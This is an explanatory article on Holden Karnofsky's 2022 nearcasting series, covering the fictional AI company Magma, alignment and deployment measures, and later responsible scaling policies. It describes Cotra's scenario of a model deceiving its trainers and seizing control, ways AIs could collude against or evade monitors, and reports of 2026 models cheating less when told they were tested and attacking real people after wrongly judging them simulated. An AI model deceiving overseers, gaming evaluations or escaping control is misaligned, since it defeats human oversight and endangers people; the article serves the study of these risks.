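# Holden Karnofsky's 2022 nearcasting series on transformative AI and how he later revisited it

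## What nearcasting is and the scenario it assumed

Nearcasting is a method of answering strategic questions about very powerful AI by assuming that it arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. One such question is what a company should do with a system that may not be safe. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the method in *AI strategy nearcasting*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 25 August 2022. In the posts that followed, he applied it to a fictional AI company called Magma.

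The series is about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world radically by speeding up science and technology. Karnofsky feared that such AI might be misaligned, pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The extreme case is an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems disempower humanity.

### A funder's problem

Someone who accepts all of this still has to decide what to fund. *How to make the best of the most important century?*, which Karnofsky published on his blog Cold Takes in September 2021, describes this difficulty by contrasting two frames. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building transformative AI too fast or too carelessly, so it makes sense to discourage heavy investment in AI research and build trust between the major powers. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is who builds it first, so it makes sense to speed up the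 countries or companies one trusts. A grant that helps a well-intentioned AI lab move faster is therefore good in the competition frame but harmful in the caution frame.

Karnofsky worried that people would overrate competition, partly because helping the good side win is more exciting than avoiding an impersonal disaster, but he took both frames seriously. The choice between them depends largely on how hard the alignment problem is, meaning how hard it is to make a powerful AI system behave as intended, including in situations unlike its training. If it is very hard, the main danger is moving too fast, but if it is easy, whoever builds the system first will probably control it, so it matters more who that is. Specialists disagreed too much to settle the question for him. Cold Takes cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put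 the chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others above 95%. Only a few activities a funder could support, including technical alignment research, looked good in either frame.

Part of the trouble, Karnofsky thought, was that people were asking about a technology that might be decades away. Nobody knows what training methods developers will use by then, how large the field of AI safety will be, or how seriously governments will take the risk. Nearcasting assumes that such conditions stay close to what they are now. The introduction to Karnofsky's LessWrong series describes it as trying to answer key strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that the key events happen in a world "otherwise relatively similar to today's". One version of the assumption is that transformative AI arrives soon and is built with methods that AI companies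 already use.

Karnofsky adapted the name from "nowcasting". The election-forecasting website FiveThirtyEight ran a "Now-Cast" that projected who would win if the election were held that day. This is easier than projecting who will win on the actual date, because the forecaster does not have to guess how opinion will change before then. Karnofsky thought it a bit much to imagine transformative AI arriving today, so he assumed a world similar to today's but not identical. He later compared the approach, for general readers of Cold Takes, to asking where a ship is pointing now before asking where it will end up.

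### The case for the method and the case against

Karnofsky gave three reasons for the exercise and called all of them speculative. The simplest is that a nearcast provides a starting point. Once people have some idea of what to do if transformative AI arrived in today's world, they can ask how the future will probably differ and adjust the advice.

He also argued that nearcasting focuses on the scenarios where thinking ahead is most useful. If transformative AI comes early, the world is more likely to be as familiar as nearcasting assumes, there is less time to work things out along the way, and the few people who prepared will have an outsized influence because everyone else is surprised. This argument can hold even if an early arrival is unlikely. In 2021 Karnofsky had estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. By his own numbers, then,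 the nearcast described a minority of possible futures, but he thought the stakes in those futures justified the effort.

The remaining reason to nearcast is that it provides some feedback. People who nearcast today and do it again some years later can see which conclusions have changed, and may learn from the changes. Karnofsky suspected that repeatedly asking "what if it is just around the corner?" would teach more than one long effort to refine a best guess about a world thirty years off. He didn't consider this a good feedback loop, but he valued it because strategy for transformative AI has hardly any others.

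Karnofsky's main reservation about nearcasting, and all work of this kind, was that people are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. Most of the best human knowledge rests on observation and experiment, which a nearcast cannot use. He therefore expected nearcasting to be far less trustworthy than good natural science, and any given nearcast to look silly in places with hindsight.

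He still thought people did too little of it. He found the evidence that humans are bad at futurism weaker than its frequent repetition suggests, and noted that earlier futurists had mostly not used what now look like good forecasting habits, such as attaching numerical probabilities to predictions. He also distrusted judging a style of thinking by its track record, since valuable work has often come from people who took up a neglected question and tried to be reasonable about it. He thought much of the skill was in distinguishing robust themes from details. For example, one can predict that average global temperature will rise over several decades without being able to say whether it will rain on a particular day a few weeks from now. Similarly, he trusted predictions about what technology will make possible at a given price more than predictions about which products people will adopt. These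 arguments support attempting nearcasts much more than they support believing the details of any one of them.

A reader of the opening post objected that the name gives nearcasting undeserved credibility by its resemblance to nowcasting, which is used in meteorology and election forecasting. Forecasters in those fields get regular feedback and have a record of success, while nearcasting has neither. The reader proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis" (SPARTA). The complaint about the label is fair, and "scenario planning" does describe the activity better. But it adds little to Karnofsky's own assessment of the method, since he had already conceded that the feedback was poor.

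### The scenario

The scenario takes its company, Magma, and many of its assumptions from a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's. Magma is the leading AI developer, and its managers have good reason to believe that they can build transformative AI within about a year. They have not built it yet, even by accident. They expect to build roughly what Karnofsky calls PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), which is AI that can do research and development.

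Magma uses what Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT. Developers train one large neural network on many kinds of task at once, from writing software to forecasting, and reward behaviour that human judges approve of or that scores well on other measures. Karnofsky simplifies this to giving the system a thumbs up or a thumbs down until it is very good at earning the thumbs up. In practice, each trial also yields information about how to adjust the network to do better on similar inputs.

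Karnofsky supposes that Magma can delay deploying a given system by 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe system in the meantime. Magma might have this time because it has an advantage in money, talent or algorithms, or because its close rivals are about as cautious as it is. The rest of the series depends on this assumption more than on any other. If every month of delay gave the lead to someone less careful, Magma would have almost nothing to decide, and there would be little point in listing safety measures that take time. Magma still cannot wait indefinitely. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a company that faces danger both from its own systems and from other developers' systems.

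In other respects, the scenario stays close to 2022. Engineers may have found better network designs, but AI still gains its abilities through trial and error, and people still cannot say much about what goes on inside a model beyond that it performs well on its tasks. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy. But it has not fully automated research, pushed economic growth above 30% a year (very roughly ten times the 2022 rate), or given anyone a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

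Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* uses a hypothetical model named Alex to explain why Magma's own product could be dangerous. Training makes Alex a capable and creative planner that understands it is a model in training and what its judges are like. Because the judges make systematic mistakes, Alex earns the most reward by looking safe and helpful at all times while deceiving them wherever deception scores better. Cotra calls this playing the training game. Penalising the deceptions that people catch may only teach Alex to be more patient. Magma then deploys many copies of Alex to do research, the world changes quickly, and humans understand less and less of what the copies are doing. Eventually, seizing control becomes the best way to achieve almost any goal, whether Alex wants high reward for ever or wants freedom and resources for some other purpose. Cotra concludes that takeover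 is more likely than not if three things hold: companies race ahead without pausing, HFDT scales up to systems that can do frontier research, and developers take only basic and obvious precautions against takeover. She assumed the first and third conditions to see what would happen without special effort, not because she claimed they were true. Karnofsky's posts then add that effort to the scenario.

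### Why the scenario moves so fast

The scenario assumes that transformative AI is a year away even though the world has changed little since 2022. Nearly all of the change must therefore come later and happen quickly. AI researchers call the passage from a familiar world to a radically different one "takeoff", and these assumptions imply a fast one. In a slow takeoff, partly automated research would have reshaped the economy well before the first transformative system appeared, so the world would already have changed too much to fit the scenario. Cotra describes a fast takeoff as decades of innovation packed into months.

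Neither author expected events to go quite like this. Karnofsky thought the real transition would be much faster than most people imagine but slower than in his scenario, and he called this a key way the scenario would probably differ from reality. Cotra also mainly expected a more gradual transition, in which companies would train and release many specialised models continuously over years instead of building one model in a laboratory and then releasing it. She gave transformative AI more than a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, and thought her simplified story was more plausible the sooner transformative AI arrived.

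Karnofsky kept the fast scenario mostly because it is easier to think about. It involves a few enormous decisions, such as whether to deploy a particular system. In a slow takeoff, a company might instead be deciding, for the twentieth time in a year, whether to ship something slightly more capable and dangerous than its last release. He preferred to reason about the large decisions and then generalise to the small ones. He also thought that early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together, so the earlier argument about stakes applies here too. The drawback is that a fast takeoff leaves out most of what people might learn from a long series of weaker systems, and Karnofsky planned to consider later how reality might differ from the scenario.

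### The posts and their readers

The second post, on alignment, followed on 29 August 2022. A third covered deployment and added a fictional monitoring body, IAIA. Karnofsky then rewrote parts of the argument for general readers of his blog. According to the Cold Takes list of posts, *Racing through a minefield*, on deployment, appeared on 22 December 2022 and *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* on 13 January 2023. In *Success without dignity*, also from 2023, he used the method to argue that humanity might escape catastrophe partly by luck.

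In a 2023 conference talk that drew heavily on Karnofsky's deployment post, the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris used the nearcast to rank kinds of technical research. He asked which research, done now, would improve the plan of a company that ended up in Magma's position and handled it as sensibly as it could. He thought a company would adopt some techniques immediately, such as training AI systems to point out flaws in the output of others. He considered interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, a long shot that would be wonderful if it worked. He especially wanted experiments that provoke misbehaviour on purpose, because researchers could then test simple remedies on real failures. He guessed that all this planning had made his previous year's research perhaps twice as good, but thought he might yet decide that the time was wasted. He later regretted the talk's relaxed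 tone, because he put the chance of AI takeover under such a plan at 10–20% if companies deployed transformative AI within ten years, and considered that unacceptable.

Two other researchers worked through the alignment post in detail and estimated the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Although they assumed the same scenario, one said 25% and the other 56%. By January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading lab by 2027. His post *What's the short timeline plan?* cites the list in Karnofsky's 2022 nearcast as one of the few published ideas for that situation. He considered the list insufficient for the stakes, but granted that Karnofsky had probably not intended it as a full plan.

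## How the imagined company would try to align its AI

Magma can build transformative AI within a year and has 6 to 24 months to make it safer. In his post of 29 August 2022, Karnofsky asked what the company could do with that time. He drew heavily on conversations with Cotra and two other researchers, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. The post is more a list of measures than a plan, and nearly every measure comes with a reason it might fail.

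Magma faces risks whether it acts or holds back. If it builds a very powerful system and uses it, whether to cure cancer or make money, the system may turn out to be misaligned and take over, which Karnofsky calls action risk. He thought that free access to the internet might be enough for such a system to exploit security holes, copy itself until the copies rivalled the human population in number, and manipulate people into helping. If Magma doesn't build such a system, it faces inaction risk, because another developer may build one, and a developer willing to take a risk that Magma refused may well be less careful.

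Magma therefore needs systems that are safe enough not to cause the catastrophe themselves but powerful enough to be useful, above all for alignment research and defence against other developers' unsafe AI.

### Four properties that are hard to train for

The most obvious property to want is value-alignment, which Karnofsky defines roughly as pursuing the objectives humans would want the system to pursue if they could fully understand what it was doing and how it was reasoning. People don't know what they would want if they understood much more than they do, so no judge can grade a system on this. Rewarding behaviour that people approve of also seems more likely to teach a system to get approval than to pursue what people would want on reflection.

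Karnofsky hoped three other properties would be somewhat easier to achieve. One is honesty, which means giving non-deceptive answers to relatively straightforward questions. An honest AI would be valuable even without value-alignment, because Magma could ask it whether a given person would end up safe, well informed and free from unusual manipulation under any proposed plan. But nobody knew how to compare a system's answer with what it "knows", or how to reward honest answers without also rewarding answers that merely look honest to the best available judges.

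Corrigibility, which means that the system lets people alter it or shut it down, has the same difficulty. In training, a system that accepts correction only until it can reliably overpower its supervisors looks just like one that would always accept it.

Legibility means actively helping people understand the system's reasoning. Suppose Magma asks for a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as the best existing one. The system could return software that people can't understand and step-by-step orders for factory workers, with no justification except that its instructions have worked before. Or it could explain the engineering well enough for a human team to build the panel independently. Magma wants the explanation, but if it rewards whatever produces a working panel, it rewards the opaque instructions just as much.

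Karnofsky saw no way to clearly and robustly train any of the four properties. He suggested that Magma try for all of them anyway, at least in a "naive version" in which systems appear to the most sophisticated supervisors to have them. Most of his other measures aim to narrow the gap between appearing to have the properties and having them.

### Rewarding the right behaviour

Magma trains its systems with rewards, so mistaken rewards teach them the wrong behaviour. Suppose an AI writes a program that seems to work but also corrupts the development environment, so that the program's performance looks better than it is. If the supervisors miss this and reward the AI, they teach it to look for tricks they won't notice. Karnofsky calls efforts to get such judgements right "accurate reinforcement".

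Supervisors could break the program into pieces small enough to check, or have one AI argue that the program is sound and another that it is not. They could have the AI share what it knows to help them judge. They could also spend much longer on each judgment, which is most feasible if the AI learns from few examples. Karnofsky suggested unusually harsh penalties for misbehaviour especially hard to detect, in the hope that penalising the cases supervisors catch would make up for the ones they miss.

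Perfectly accurate rewards would stop Magma from actively teaching its systems to deceive, but they would not determine what a system does in situations that training never covered, because quite different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training.

### Situations that training cannot reproduce

The unfamiliar situation that matters most is a real chance to take control. A deployed system may get many such chances, and Magma can't stage a real one. The main remedy Karnofsky discusses is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalise that behaviour. Besides inventing inputs themselves, they can change one slightly, see whether bad behaviour becomes more likely, and continue in that direction. He hoped that enough of this would teach a system that apparent opportunities to misbehave usually aren't real, so that it would hesitate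 even when one was.

He gave a numerical example of how far Magma could take this. In the first round, Magma finds and trains out bad behaviour in cases that it estimates make up about 1% of those in training. In the next, it works on the worst 1% of those cases, or 1 in 10,000 of the original ones. After five rounds, the fraction is 1 in 10 billion. In some sense, Magma has then trained out the worst ten-billionth of the behaviour that would turn up if training went on long enough.

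Karnofsky thought the real-world risk of a catastrophe could be higher than 1 in 10 billion, because that figure covers only cases that training can generate. Deployment would probably bring situations and opportunities that neither ordinary nor adversarial training had contained, and more rounds of training would not remove this difference. He also worried that a sufficiently capable system would realize that its earlier punishments had come from tests and that it could get away with misbehaving once deployed.

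One possible answer is what Christiano calls relaxed adversarial training, in which developers simulate inputs that they cannot produce. With a language model, for example, they might find out how it would continue a text that opens with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had in 2022. If Magma could simulate a takeover opportunity that well, Karnofsky would worry only about vastly superintelligent systems recognizing the tests. He did not know whether the technique was feasible.

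By late 2026, AI systems often recognised tests, and there was some evidence that this changed their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by its Claude Mythos 5.2 model in 43% of audit transcripts, against 32–36% for three other recent models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which its author calls very tentative, found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on one task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task measured behaviour. This drop is a small instance of the pattern Karnofsky feared.

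A system can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and the model frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. Karnofsky had hoped that a system would hold back if it suspected an illusion, but here the model attacked anyway.

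### Closing vulnerabilities and testing for trouble

In case training fails, Karnofsky wanted Magma to block the ways a misaligned system could escape or gain influence. Magma's own AI could help find and patch ordinary security holes. Because a misaligned system could also exploit people, Magma should watch for staff whom an AI could blackmail, and train supervisors to resist persuasion techniques that work as well for false claims as for true ones. It should also limit its systems' autonomy, for example by asking for a readable guide to developing a technology instead of letting an AI do the whole job.

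These precautions limit the damage a misaligned system can do. They may also deter a system that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed. But Magma's defences have to stay ahead of its systems' abilities, and a capable enough system could suggest security improvements that look sensible but create new vulnerabilities. Some of the better defences, such as a secure operating system, also take much longer to build than patches for individual flaws.

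Magma would also test whether any of this was working. It could take a program that had passed its normal checks and examine it with a hundred times the usual effort. Karnofsky thought that if this audit found hidden misbehaviour, Magma should conclude that its methods were failing, look for fundamental improvements and warn others, rather than simply penalise the misbehaviour and move on.

He also proposed giving a system a reason to reveal that it wants control. Magma places the system in a virtual environment where it is supposed to help weaker AIs but could seize control instead. The company commits to spending $10 million running the environment and then shutting down both it and the system, whatever the system does. Because Magma will not punish a takeover, a system that wants control has little reason to hide it. The system might still behave well in the hope that some future AI would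 seize power and reward it, but Karnofsky hoped it would find this gamble unattractive.

That test is suitable only for a system too weak to escape into the real world, and much of the testing programme has a similar limit. Karnofsky wanted Magma to vary its training methods on weaker models and look for "scaling laws for alignment", or regular patterns in which kinds of system are most dangerous. But systems that understand their situation and have real opportunities to overpower their supervisors would probably be unsafe to experiment on, so Magma would have to extrapolate from the weaker models to the cases it cared about most.

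### Reading, limiting and cross-checking AI systems

All of this would be easier if people could read a model's internal state. Karnofsky hoped that researchers might detect deceptive intent directly, or even turn a model into readable code and edit its goals, though they could do very little of this in 2022. He saw a danger in using such methods for training, because a model penalised for internal states that look dishonest may learn to disguise them. The check is much more informative if Magma uses it only for testing, since training then hasn't rewarded the model for disguising those states.

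Magma could also build deliberately limited systems. Some might lack awareness of their own situation, or be "myopic", concerned only with immediate results. Magma might reward others for plans that look good to people, regardless of what happens when the plans are carried out. Such a system would gain nothing by secretly manipulating the outside world, although it could still try to mislead the person reading the plan. Karnofsky doubted that limited systems would be enough for Magma's purposes, but thought they could help supervise stronger ones.

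Karnofsky considered it central to have a variety of AIs check one another. An AI checking another for deception only has to notice the opportunities that the other AI notices and humans miss, so it doesn't have to be more capable than humans in general. People would still have to settle disputes, and when one AI accuses another of lying, either could be the liar. The AIs might also collude against their supervisors. His main countermeasure was to vary the systems' size, information and incentives, which would make it harder for them to coordinate. He didn't think the arrangement had to be perfect, since even a small increase in the odds of catching deception could make deception much less rewarding.

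Developers now use several of these measures. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is typical for one frontier AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning, but that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for security incidents in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an earlier scan. In its audits, Anthropic also uses tools for reading models' internal states. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers sandboxing, the security of model weights and an overall assessment of the risk from misalignment, and includes Claude's review of that assessment. By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for the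 5.1 models attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

### What would decide the outcome

Karnofsky thought Magma could succeed even if some measures failed, or be in trouble even if some worked. He thought a few broad facts would matter more, such as whether training tends to produce deceptive systems at all, though he considered it unlikely that Magma would avoid that problem.

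Karnofsky was extremely pessimistic about a world in which AI systems quickly became far more capable than their supervisors. Such systems could see through adversarial training, disguise their internal states and overwhelm people with false accusations that nobody could sort out. He suspected that many of the people most confident of failure were picturing such a world, often because they expected a sudden jump in capability. Optimists tended to imagine small steps, in which people align a system slightly more capable than themselves and then use it to align the next one.

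Some optimists add that even a sudden breakthrough doesn't have to lead to a large step, because developers could run the new algorithm on relatively little computing power and get a weaker system. Karnofsky found this plausible and knew of no good counter-argument. But while a careful company could do this, one in a hurry might still run the strongest version it had.

If the gap stayed manageable, much would depend on whether AIs could usefully check one another. If they could, they might take over much of the work of aligning their successors, or produce warnings convincing enough to gain more time. Otherwise, Karnofsky expected reliable supervision to become very hard. Even success might be temporary, because Magma's systems might be safe only because its checks were stronger than their ability to evade them, and each more capable generation would put that balance at risk again. He hoped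 that advanced AI would eventually help build systems that posed no threat even without such checks, but this might require extraordinary capabilities or prove impossible.

Karnofsky also considered how careful companies would be. An incautious developer might simply train away whatever misbehaviour it noticed and neglect security because its systems did not yet seem dangerous. One of these systems could then escape and create back doors for more advanced systems to use later. Karnofsky thought that Magma might benefit from doing much more safety work than a useful product would justify, and that one careless company could make success very difficult for everyone. But a few high-profile accidents short of an existential catastrophe might make companies and regulators much more cautious.

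He gave no single probability, but had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in this scenario under 10% or over 90%. He saw a solid hope that the few leading developers would all invest heavily in safety and accept long delays. But he could also easily imagine at least one being reckless, and he thought even universal caution might not be enough. His range excludes only very confident views, but some specialists had expressed such views on a similar question in the survey he had cited a year earlier. He concluded that the risk was serious and that taking it more seriously would probably reduce it.

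### A more sceptical reply

The two researchers who later worked through the post in detail had less faith in some of its central measures. They were not convinced that debates between AIs tend towards the truth. The theoretical argument for debate assumes that human judges reason perfectly, and debates between people don't reliably favour whoever is right. One experiment had found that AI-written critiques helped people notice more flaws in summaries, but the researchers saw no evidence that the critiques helped people tell better summaries from worse ones. They granted that debate might suit particular questions, such as whether a model's internal state implies an intent to kill people later.

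They also questioned how much a small chance of detection would achieve. They imagined supervisors who believe they catch half of all deceptions of some kind, and double the penalty to compensate, but really catch only 5%. Suppose honest work earns a system 1 point, undetected deception earns 2, and the doubled penalty is 2. If the supervisors did catch half, deception would earn an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 points, which is less than honest work earns. At the true rate, it earns an average of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 points, which is more.

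A penalty of 20 points would reduce this to 0.9, slightly less than honest work earns. But if the supervisors also mistake 5% of honest work for deception, honest work earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 points, and the system does better by doing nothing. Harsh penalties work only if supervisors know how much deception they miss and rarely punish good behaviour by mistake. The system must also pursue the rewards themselves, which training may not ensure. Karnofsky had only said that a small increase in detection could help a lot, so the disagreement is mostly about how many other conditions must be met first.

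The more pessimistic of the two researchers also doubted that rewarding good-looking plans would keep very advanced systems safe. Supervisors can approve bad plans, and much expert judgement may be hard to break into steps that a weaker judge can check. The researcher argued by comparison that a million mediocre chess players could not pool their skills to beat one of the world's best.

This researcher gave Magma the 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and expected that a few months of full-time thought could move the figure to between 10% and 50%. The other's 56% had a range of 42% to 78%. The estimates differ partly because the two researchers made different assumptions about what Magma had to achieve. The first assumed that it must eventually build an AI that humanity could safely trust with full control of the future. The second assumed, for simplicity, that it is enough for AI systems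 to try to do what people intend. Both central estimates imply a risk within Karnofsky's 10–90% range.

They were less hopeful than he was that more effort would help. The more pessimistic researcher thought that losing half the talent working on AI risk would reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe by only about 3% in relative terms, because success depended largely on how hard alignment turns out to be. The other researcher's estimate was 0.4%.

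## How the company and a monitoring agency would handle deployment

Even if Magma's alignment work goes well enough that the company might trust its new system, it must still decide when to release the system and what to use it for, without knowing for certain how safe it is or how close rivals are. Karnofsky calls this the deployment problem. His 2022 post sets out what Magma should do and adds an outside body that monitors every AI developer.

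Karnofsky called the monitoring agency IAIA, for International AI Agency, after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would track projects that might produce transformative AI and act against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit that companies let in voluntarily to an agency backed by a treaty. Karnofsky mostly imagined that its power would come from its standing, because it had attracted top experts and governments tended to follow its advice. Laws could help, for example if the US Congress authorised the executive in advance to act on IAIA's recommendations. He wanted the agency to be able to adapt, rather than follow a fixed rulebook in which particular events trigger particular responses.

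He also assumed that Magma and IAIA both act for humanity's long-term good, and that each believes this of the other. He admitted the assumption was rosy, but it let him consider many strategies that might be possible. With less trust, Magma might have to rely on measures that don't need IAIA's cooperation, and IAIA might become its adversary.

*Racing through a minefield*, the shorter version for general readers, compares AI developers to racers crossing a minefield. Each wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine that endangers them all. Karnofsky found the situation nerve-racking even if alignment is fairly easy. If a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, some of the many developers might still skip the extra effort.

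### Before any system is both transformative and aligned

Karnofsky divides the scenario into three phases with blurry boundaries. In the first, Magma is close to building transformative AI, or has built it but can't trust it enough to release it. Magma's main job is alignment. It must also protect its models' weights, the numbers produced by an expensive training run, because anyone who steals them can run a copy cheaply. Good security also helps contain the company's own systems while they remain untrustworthy.

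Magma should also try to make deals with competitors. Two companies may race even if both would prefer to go slowly, because each fears the other. A merger, shares in each other's success or an agreement to exchange safety research could reduce some of that pressure, though antitrust law limits how closely competitors may cooperate. Karnofsky thought such deals would become easier once Magma was clearly ahead, since companies in 2022 seemed to disagree radically about which of them would matter in the long run.

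Magma would also produce what he calls public goods, such as demonstrations of an AI manipulating its supervisors and evidence about which alignment methods work. Evidence that the danger is small would be valuable as well, because it would let careful developers move ahead with more confidence.

Meanwhile, IAIA tries to learn the state of every major AI project and get other developers to behave like Magma. It can use persuasion or offer endorsements that help a company recruit staff and obtain computing power. If it has legal authority, it may be able to penalise companies or shut them down. Karnofsky also mentions a speculative tool, AI chips whose use outsiders could monitor or that they could even switch off. Rivals could agree to give each other this access, somewhat as the Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly over one another's territory.

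Magma and IAIA must be careful about what they tell whom, which Karnofsky calls selective information sharing. A warning about likely security holes should spread widely, because it can make even a reckless developer safer. The weights of a powerful but unaligned model should be kept secret, because a reckless developer who got them could run the model. Much information falls between these two cases, because evidence of how dangerous AI has become is often also evidence of how capable it is. Karnofsky wanted Magma and IAIA to be able to share such evidence with cautious companies without publishing it. He left open how they would decide which companies were cautious, which is awkward because Magma would be judging its own competitors.

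The phase ends when Magma can be confident that one of its systems is very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. At that point Magma has only made particular systems safe enough for particular uses, so Karnofsky avoids saying that it has "solved" alignment.

### While others may still release unsafe systems

In the second phase, Magma can use its aligned AI to reduce the danger from everyone else's. It can align a stronger system to stay ahead. It can sell or give away tools that patch security holes, leaving a misaligned AI fewer ways to spread. Ordinary commercial products also help, because careless developers find it harder to make money when good, safe AI is already on the market. Magma can also search its data for signs of misaligned systems and expose them.

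IAIA can raise its standards as Magma's methods improve. For example, it might require any system above a certain capability level to do as well on alignment tests as it would if built with the best known techniques. With enough authority, it could require organisations to admit AIs that watch for misaligned ones, though Karnofsky expected the details to be difficult. Magma and IAIA might also restrict some products to countries that allow inspections of their AI projects.

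An aligned system can still do harm if its user wants it to. Karnofsky thought this danger was relatively unexplored and discussed it only briefly. Developers could train systems to refuse dangerous requests, with different limits for different users, much as a background check affects which weapons a person can buy. But he had gathered from a conversation with an AI researcher that others could undo such training fairly easily.

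Karnofsky hoped that safe systems' advantage would sustain itself. They would arrive first, attract users and money because people trusted them, and help build the next safe generation before anyone built a dangerous equivalent. But alignment methods may fail on stronger systems, or careless developers may spend more. Attack may also be so much easier than defence that dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even when safe ones have several times their resources. In that case, Magma and IAIA would have to prevent nearly every dangerous release.

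If the company and IAIA concluded in either of the first two phases that milder measures would not be enough, they would turn to governments. IAIA would recommend, or order if it could, that governments suppress dangerous AI projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military force. Karnofsky worried that a clumsy warning might persuade a government to deploy the most advanced AI it could before its rivals did, so he wanted the people delivering the warning to already have strong relationships with officials.

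As a last resort, Magma might release a system that it knew could cause a catastrophe, because others were about to release something worse. Karnofsky wanted a high bar for this decision, since any developer is likely to be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it goes first.

### After the threat of misaligned AI has faded

The third phase begins when there is very little risk of anyone releasing dangerously misaligned AI. By then, the world may be hard to recognise, with many developers running very powerful systems. The main danger is that people will use AI to seize power and perhaps make a bad political order permanent.

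If several groups have a real chance of lasting global dominance, Magma might help a relatively good coalition win, while IAIA tries to broker a peaceful division of power. If the world still consists of governments that mostly respect each other's borders, Karnofsky would have AI developers try to make people more capable and more concerned for others. He doesn't say when this phase would end. It is the least developed part of the plan, and having a company help choose a dominant power fits poorly with his general aim of leaving existing governments in place.

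### How the size of the lead changes the advice

Much depends on Magma's lead over its rivals. In an invented example, Magma's new system fails a safety test because auditors catch it hiding a flaw in its own code. Repairing the training method and repeating the tests will take eight months, and the nearest rival is 12 months behind. Magma should hold the system back, make the repair and use the failed test to warn IAIA and other cautious developers. If the new version passes, Magma can spend the four months before the rival catches up patching security holes and aligning a successor.

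If the lead is only one month, the rival will have a comparable system seven months before the repair is finished. Waiting still avoids the danger from Magma's own system, but Magma won't have a safe system in time to help with the rival's. Magma should therefore show the rival evidence from the failed test and propose a merger or a joint delay. IAIA should examine the rival's system, press the rival to hold it back if it is unsafe, and turn to governments if pressure fails.

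To justify releasing its faulty system before a rival does, Magma would need good reason to think both that its system is safer and that it could reduce the danger from the rival's. Suppose Magma estimates the chance of catastrophe at 10% from its own system and 30% from the rival's. If releasing its own would reliably stop the rival's release, the overall risk falls from 30% to 10%. But if the rival goes ahead anyway and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%.

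### What Karnofsky wanted done in 2022

Karnofsky thought that work towards something like IAIA should arguably have begun already. People could work out how to monitor AI projects around the world and tell whether a system is dangerous. They could also gain experience collecting information from several labs and making it useful to governments. But he did not want anyone to push for a regulatory body yet, and he doubted that heavy regulation would be productive at the time.

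Karnofsky wanted AI companies to build extremely strong security and prepare legal agreements for sharing information with trusted competitors. He also wanted them to learn to restrict news of exciting capabilities, because such news might draw in careless developers, and to find out which officials would listen if transformative AI turned out to be close.

Karnofsky did not expect market incentives to produce most of this. A company has commercial reasons to keep out ordinary hackers, but not necessarily a determined state, and a product may be safe enough to sell long before it is safe enough to rule out a catastrophe. One reader doubted that society was competent enough to carry out such a plan and asked about building better institutions, for example through prediction markets. Karnofsky replied that such reforms might well come too late. He preferred to identify specific measures against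 the biggest risks and then ask which institutions would help, which he said was one reason for his interest in nearcasting and AI safety standards.

Karnofsky also wrote two stories in which things go well, and linked to them in 2023. He describes one as assuming a relatively gradual takeoff and the other a more abrupt one. In both, a leading lab and a standards-and-monitoring organisation make many good choices, although he thought things might go well through luck even without those choices. In the deployment post, he considered it central to such outcomes that careful developers have the most advanced systems, and enough time to make them safe before careless developers release anything comparable. He also thought the situation looked much better if Magma's systems passed the key safety tests on the first try.

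### If-then commitments

In 2023, Karnofsky worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to develop a voluntary version of such standards, called responsible scaling policies. A company with such a policy makes if-then commitments to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks.

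Karnofsky also promoted standards and monitoring in a July 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). They were one of four parts of his plan, alongside alignment research, information security and a successful, careful AI lab. He also reminded listeners that he was married to the president of Anthropic.

He later explained that he had wanted these policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards and to give regulators tested practices to build on. A substantial voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. METR wrote in its first post on the idea that companies could include an escape clause. Under this clause, a company could continue development if other developers' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted the alternatives, provided it admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

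About a year after Anthropic adopted its policy, Karnofsky began spending much of his time advising the company on it. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a major revision the next month.

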